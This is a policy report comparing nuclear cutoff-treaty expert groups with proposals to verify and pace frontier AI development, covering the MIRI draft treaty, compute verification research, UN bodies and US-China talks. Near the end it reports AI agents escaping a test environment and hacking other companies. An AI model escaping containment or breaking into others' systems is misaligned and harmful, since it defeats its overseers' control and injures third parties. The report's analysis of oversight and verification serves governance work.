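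Pakistan's presence did not make agreement much easier. The first group produced a list of principles but could not agree on what to do next. One suggestion was to study creating a permanent body of scientists, modelled on the Group of Scientific Experts. VERTIC had discussed a similar plan in April 2017 with 33 researchers, diplomats and officials in Vienna and Pretoria. They thought scientists could usefully do joint research while politics was unfavourable, but VERTIC warned that the subject was much broader than seismology and that some of the items to be checked were highly sensitive.

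The second group spent much of its time on this plan without reaching agreement. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) records that some experts called a scientific group "premature" because there was no treaty to verify. They argued that different treaties need different checks, so the parties to each treaty should work out how to verify it. They added that scientists without access to secret weapon designs could not contribute much.

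Supporters replied that a scientific group could find the gaps in existing knowledge and develop options for later negotiators, as the seismologists had done. Another answer to the objection is that governments are unlikely to sign a disarmament treaty if nobody knows how to verify it. If work on verification must also wait for a treaty, neither will appear. The whole group agreed that it was worth studying "general aspects" of verification that could apply to many kinds of agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all such work must wait for a treaty.

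The objection is partly right about disarmament, because a treaty might cover warheads, missiles, factories or all of them, and each would need different methods. The seismologists did not know the wording of their treaty either, but they knew they had to detect explosions. Work on a cutoff is closer to theirs, because inspectors will have to check enrichment and reprocessing plants however governments define fissile material. Research on those plants will therefore probably be useful. The point about secrecy is harder to answer, at least for naval fuel.

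In autumn 2025 the First Committee backed the scientific group anyway, by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Under the resolution, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Secretary-General is to choose 21 members for their technical expertise after a wide call for nominations. The group is to hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029. By early December 2026 it had therefore not yet started its sessions, and the only step due at the Assembly that autumn was a briefing on the preparations.

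The design corrects two faults of the cutoff groups. Members should be specialists rather than mainly diplomats, and if they cannot agree, each may put their own view in the report. Several of the suggested topics would also matter for a cutoff treaty, including declaring nuclear material, converting material with secret characteristics and placing material under international safeguards.

But the new group has only eight weeks of meetings, the same as the 2014–15 cutoff group. The Group of Scientific Experts met for about that long every two years. Under the resolution, the new group is to consider technical problems and appraise existing knowledge; the text does not mention running tests. The Assembly will decide after the 2029 report whether to extend the group's work. Unless governments pay for experiments in the meantime, the scientists will have little new evidence to report.

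## Who proposes similar groundwork for limits on AI, and does the comparison hold?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged Washington, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. No government had agreed to impose such limits. The employees warned that once AI can automate AI research, progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted a way to coordinate a slowdown because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

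The website listed 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the total slightly higher. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. They did not say which organisation should do the work, what the tools would be or what should trigger their use.

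Anthropic had gone further in June, calling for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models, not just preparing to slow it.

### A draft agreement with preparatory stages

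Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already published a far more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely.

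The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. The United States and China would form the initial executive council, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body below the council.

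Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. They therefore list things governments could do now, such as locating AI chips, developing tamper-resistant ways to show how a chip is being used, paying for trial inspections and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. They also sketch a hypothetical six-stage path. In the first stage, the two governments would issue a joint declaration and research on verification would begin. In the second, they would notify each other of large training runs and work on prototypes. In the third, they would negotiate limits while testing the inspection methods, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages concern the eventual safe development of superintelligence.

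*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. As with the cutoff treaty, people outside government could write a complete draft long before governments wanted to negotiate one.

### Research on how to check compliance

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several treaty proposals and finds that they depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". These mechanisms include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

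*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. The hardware methods need more research, pilot programmes and testing by people who try to defeat them. The paper suggests that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American defence research agency, could fund this work, and that companies could volunteer for pilots.

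*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with a harder target, since researchers can improve AI without a large data centre. It lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on research but "remains agnostic" about which research to ban. That division is sensible, but it leaves negotiators with much the same gap as the cutoff reports, which described inspections without settling what they should cover.

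Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States may do better to regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which had earlier published a plan that put international coordination first.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | What it would produce | Intended next step |
|---|---|---|---|
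| *Pacing the Frontier* | An international effort with American support | Technical and governance tools | An option to slow down |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then other countries | Chip tracking and tested inspection methods | A binding halt |
| Baker and colleagues | Research funders, companies and public agencies | Tested ways to check how people use chips | Whatever rules governments choose |
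| Lifland and colleagues | The United States | Domestic limits | An international version |

### The international bodies that already exist

General Assembly resolution 79/325 is the basis for two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University describes the panel's job as turning scattered research into a factual baseline, and the Dialogue as a place for governments, companies and others to discuss policy. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The members serve in a personal capacity, which should make it easier for them to reach conclusions than it was for the diplomats in the cutoff groups, but also means that no government has accepted what they conclude.

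The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its* (2026) gives its purpose as a "shared evidence base" for governments. The Secretary-General told governments "Do not wait" at the launch (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027.

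The International AI Safety Report does a similar job outside this process. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that more than 100 independent experts wrote the latest edition, published on 3 February 2026, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. That edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Such a review can help governments agree on the risks, but it does not test an inspection device or propose treaty text.

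Of these talks, only those on autonomous weapons now have a mandate to write rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight.

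About 100 countries had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The members left open whether the rules would be binding. Their new mandate is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). AFP's headline was more hopeful, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Both headlines are defensible, because the members now have a mandate to write a text, but Russia or any other party can still block the result in two years' time. The Conference on Disarmament also adopted a mandate for the cutoff treaty in 2009 and never acted on it.

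Even a strong agreement there would restrict how armies use AI in weapons, not how capable a company may make its next model.

### Where the nuclear comparison comes from

Researchers on AI agreements draw heavily on nuclear arms control. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers inspections under non-proliferation treaties, American–Russian arms treaties and test bans. Scher and colleagues cite the NPT, the START treaties, test bans and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) draws on the test-ban negotiations and the seismologists who prepared for them. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement cites no treaty, although one signatory's comment likens AI that improves AI to a nuclear chain reaction.

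None of these authors bases an argument on the cutoff expert groups, so the comparison is this report's own. Some are cautious about precedents in general. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher writes that the precedents show similar things have happened "to some extent", not that such a treaty would be normal.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

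An inspector under a cutoff treaty would measure kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An inspector checking limits on AI could measure three things, but none is a very close match for fissile material.

| What inspectors would measure | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Centrifuges | The same chips do permitted and banned work |
| Training runs, in FLOP | New production of HEU | A run of a given size yields a more capable model each year |
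| Capabilities | None | Nobody can reliably predict them before training |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that compares chips with fissile material on the grounds that both are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Chips seem more like centrifuges, since both are equipment that can make one product after another. The product of a training run is a model, and anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can copy it. According to the review, the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A thief who stole 25 kilograms of HEU would have only that amount, but a stolen model could soon be running in a dozen countries.

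Large data centres are easier to find than secret enrichment plants, which Podvig called virtually undetectable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, so enforcing the draft's limit of 16 would depend heavily on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police.

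The draft treats intent much as Podvig's version of the cutoff does. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, just as undeclared new HEU would break Podvig's rule whatever the state wanted it for.

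The dispute over existing stocks also has a counterpart in AI. Scher and colleagues reject a rule that would cover only new chips, because the chips already in use could be enough for a dangerous training run. They cannot cover existing models in the same way. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10²⁴ threshold, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The draft would leave these models in use and restrict further training of them.

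A country that was behind could object that a freeze on AI would preserve the leader's advantage, as Pakistan objects to a ban on future production of fissile material. But the gap in AI may be smaller. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### How fast the definitions go out of date

The 20 per cent threshold for HEU dates from the 1950s and is still usable, because the physics of uranium has not changed. The four definitions the 2014–15 group discussed would make as much sense to a negotiator today as they did then.

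A FLOP threshold goes out of date much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The draft would not require monitoring of a run that size, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week. Progress could be faster if AI takes over more of the research.

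This is why the draft would ban some research as well as large training runs. It would also let the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Many of the cutoff experts also wanted a quick way to update technical definitions as a precaution against a new weapon material, whereas an AI agreement would use one routinely.

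The amount of computing used in training may also stop being the right thing to measure. Daley points out that some models gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without another training run. He still thinks training is worth monitoring in the near term, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power, but says it is not "a permanent proxy".

Early work on exact thresholds could therefore be obsolete before any negotiator reads it. Work on how to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets should last longer, at least while frontier AI needs data centres.

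Governments themselves have made little progress on definitions. The White House said in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have agreed on a name, which the Conference could not do for its committee in 1998, but inspectors could not tell from the name what to look for.

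### Companies hold much of the knowledge

The cutoff groups could rely on officials because governments know how their own military nuclear plants work. With frontier AI, private companies hold much of the equivalent knowledge. A panel of diplomats would have trouble judging whether a developer could disguise a banned training run as routine use of an older model.

This could be an advantage, because two companies could let outside researchers try to defeat a monitoring device at a data centre without any UN body's permission, while testing an inspection of submarine fuel requires a navy's consent. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beneath the July statement that he would like AI labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

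But the signatures do not commit the companies to anything, and the companies are rivals with secrets to protect from each other and from foreign governments. Daley describes how a monitor checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a lab organises its most valuable work. He wants systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected.

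The information barriers that physicists designed for warheads have the same purpose. Daley sees an extra difficulty with AI, because a rival could store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with better AI. A state that expects this may refuse access that would be safe today.

### Washington and Beijing

Pakistan, the government whose consent was missing, did not take part in the cutoff groups. An AI agreement would need fewer governments at the start, mainly the United States and China. Others would matter later, especially Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

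The US and China took a small step in September 2026, when they agreed after a three-day summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

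Scher and colleagues recommend a hotline of this kind among other preparations, but a hotline does not show that either government would accept a limit. Daley thinks a limited exchange of warnings is plausible if both governments expect the race to continue without a lasting winner. If one of them thinks a large lead would be decisive and permanent, it has little reason to let the other monitor it.

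In the cutoff dispute, the states with the largest stocks are mostly comfortable with a freeze, but Pakistan is not. In AI, both sides could dislike a freeze, the leader because it would give up the chance to pull further ahead and the other because it would stay behind. An agreement that either of two sides can veto may therefore be as hard to reach as one that any of 65 states can veto.

### Saving time later

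The best argument for starting early is that some of the work cannot be rushed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that part of the research needs "substantial serial time", meaning that each step must finish before the next can begin, so more money or staff may not speed it up much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand capable states, plus further time to install them. Governments that began only after a disaster would have to rely on inspectors in every large data centre or go without verification.

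Political interest can also appear quickly. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace" AI development. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a serious enough threat can get even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

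Baker's 2023 study adds a reason to start with a small, incomplete scheme. All of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A modest AI scheme could likewise create legal powers and habits for governments to extend later.

The test-ban seismologists are a better model for this kind of preparation than the cutoff groups. Daley still calls them an imperfect model, because they took two decades and worked within an established system of arms control. He proposes short cycles of testing that experts can revise as AI changes, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises.

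### Putting off the decision

Governments and companies can also do groundwork instead of deciding on limits. A company could support the July statement and continue training larger models while the tools were unfinished. Meyer's complaint that the cutoff groups created an "illusion of progress" would apply to an AI effort with no deadline and no agreed use for its results.

More research may not bring the two sides closer. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not seismology. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable way of cheating as a reason for further study. More intrusive monitoring in response would increase the fear of spying, and governments might restrict access again.

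Delay also does more harm with AI than with fissile material. An inspector could still count this year's Pakistani plutonium next year. But during a year of AI progress, more chips spread around the world and a violator comes to need less computing power, which can make inspections less effective. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments could make reliable monitoring impossible.

Lifland and colleagues propose regulating American companies first, which would avoid some of this delay because Congress could act while the international research continued. To the objection that China would catch up, they reply that slower American progress would slow China too, because its companies would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. That may be true while Chinese developers depend on American advances, but it gives the United States only a limited time to turn its own rules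 into an agreement.
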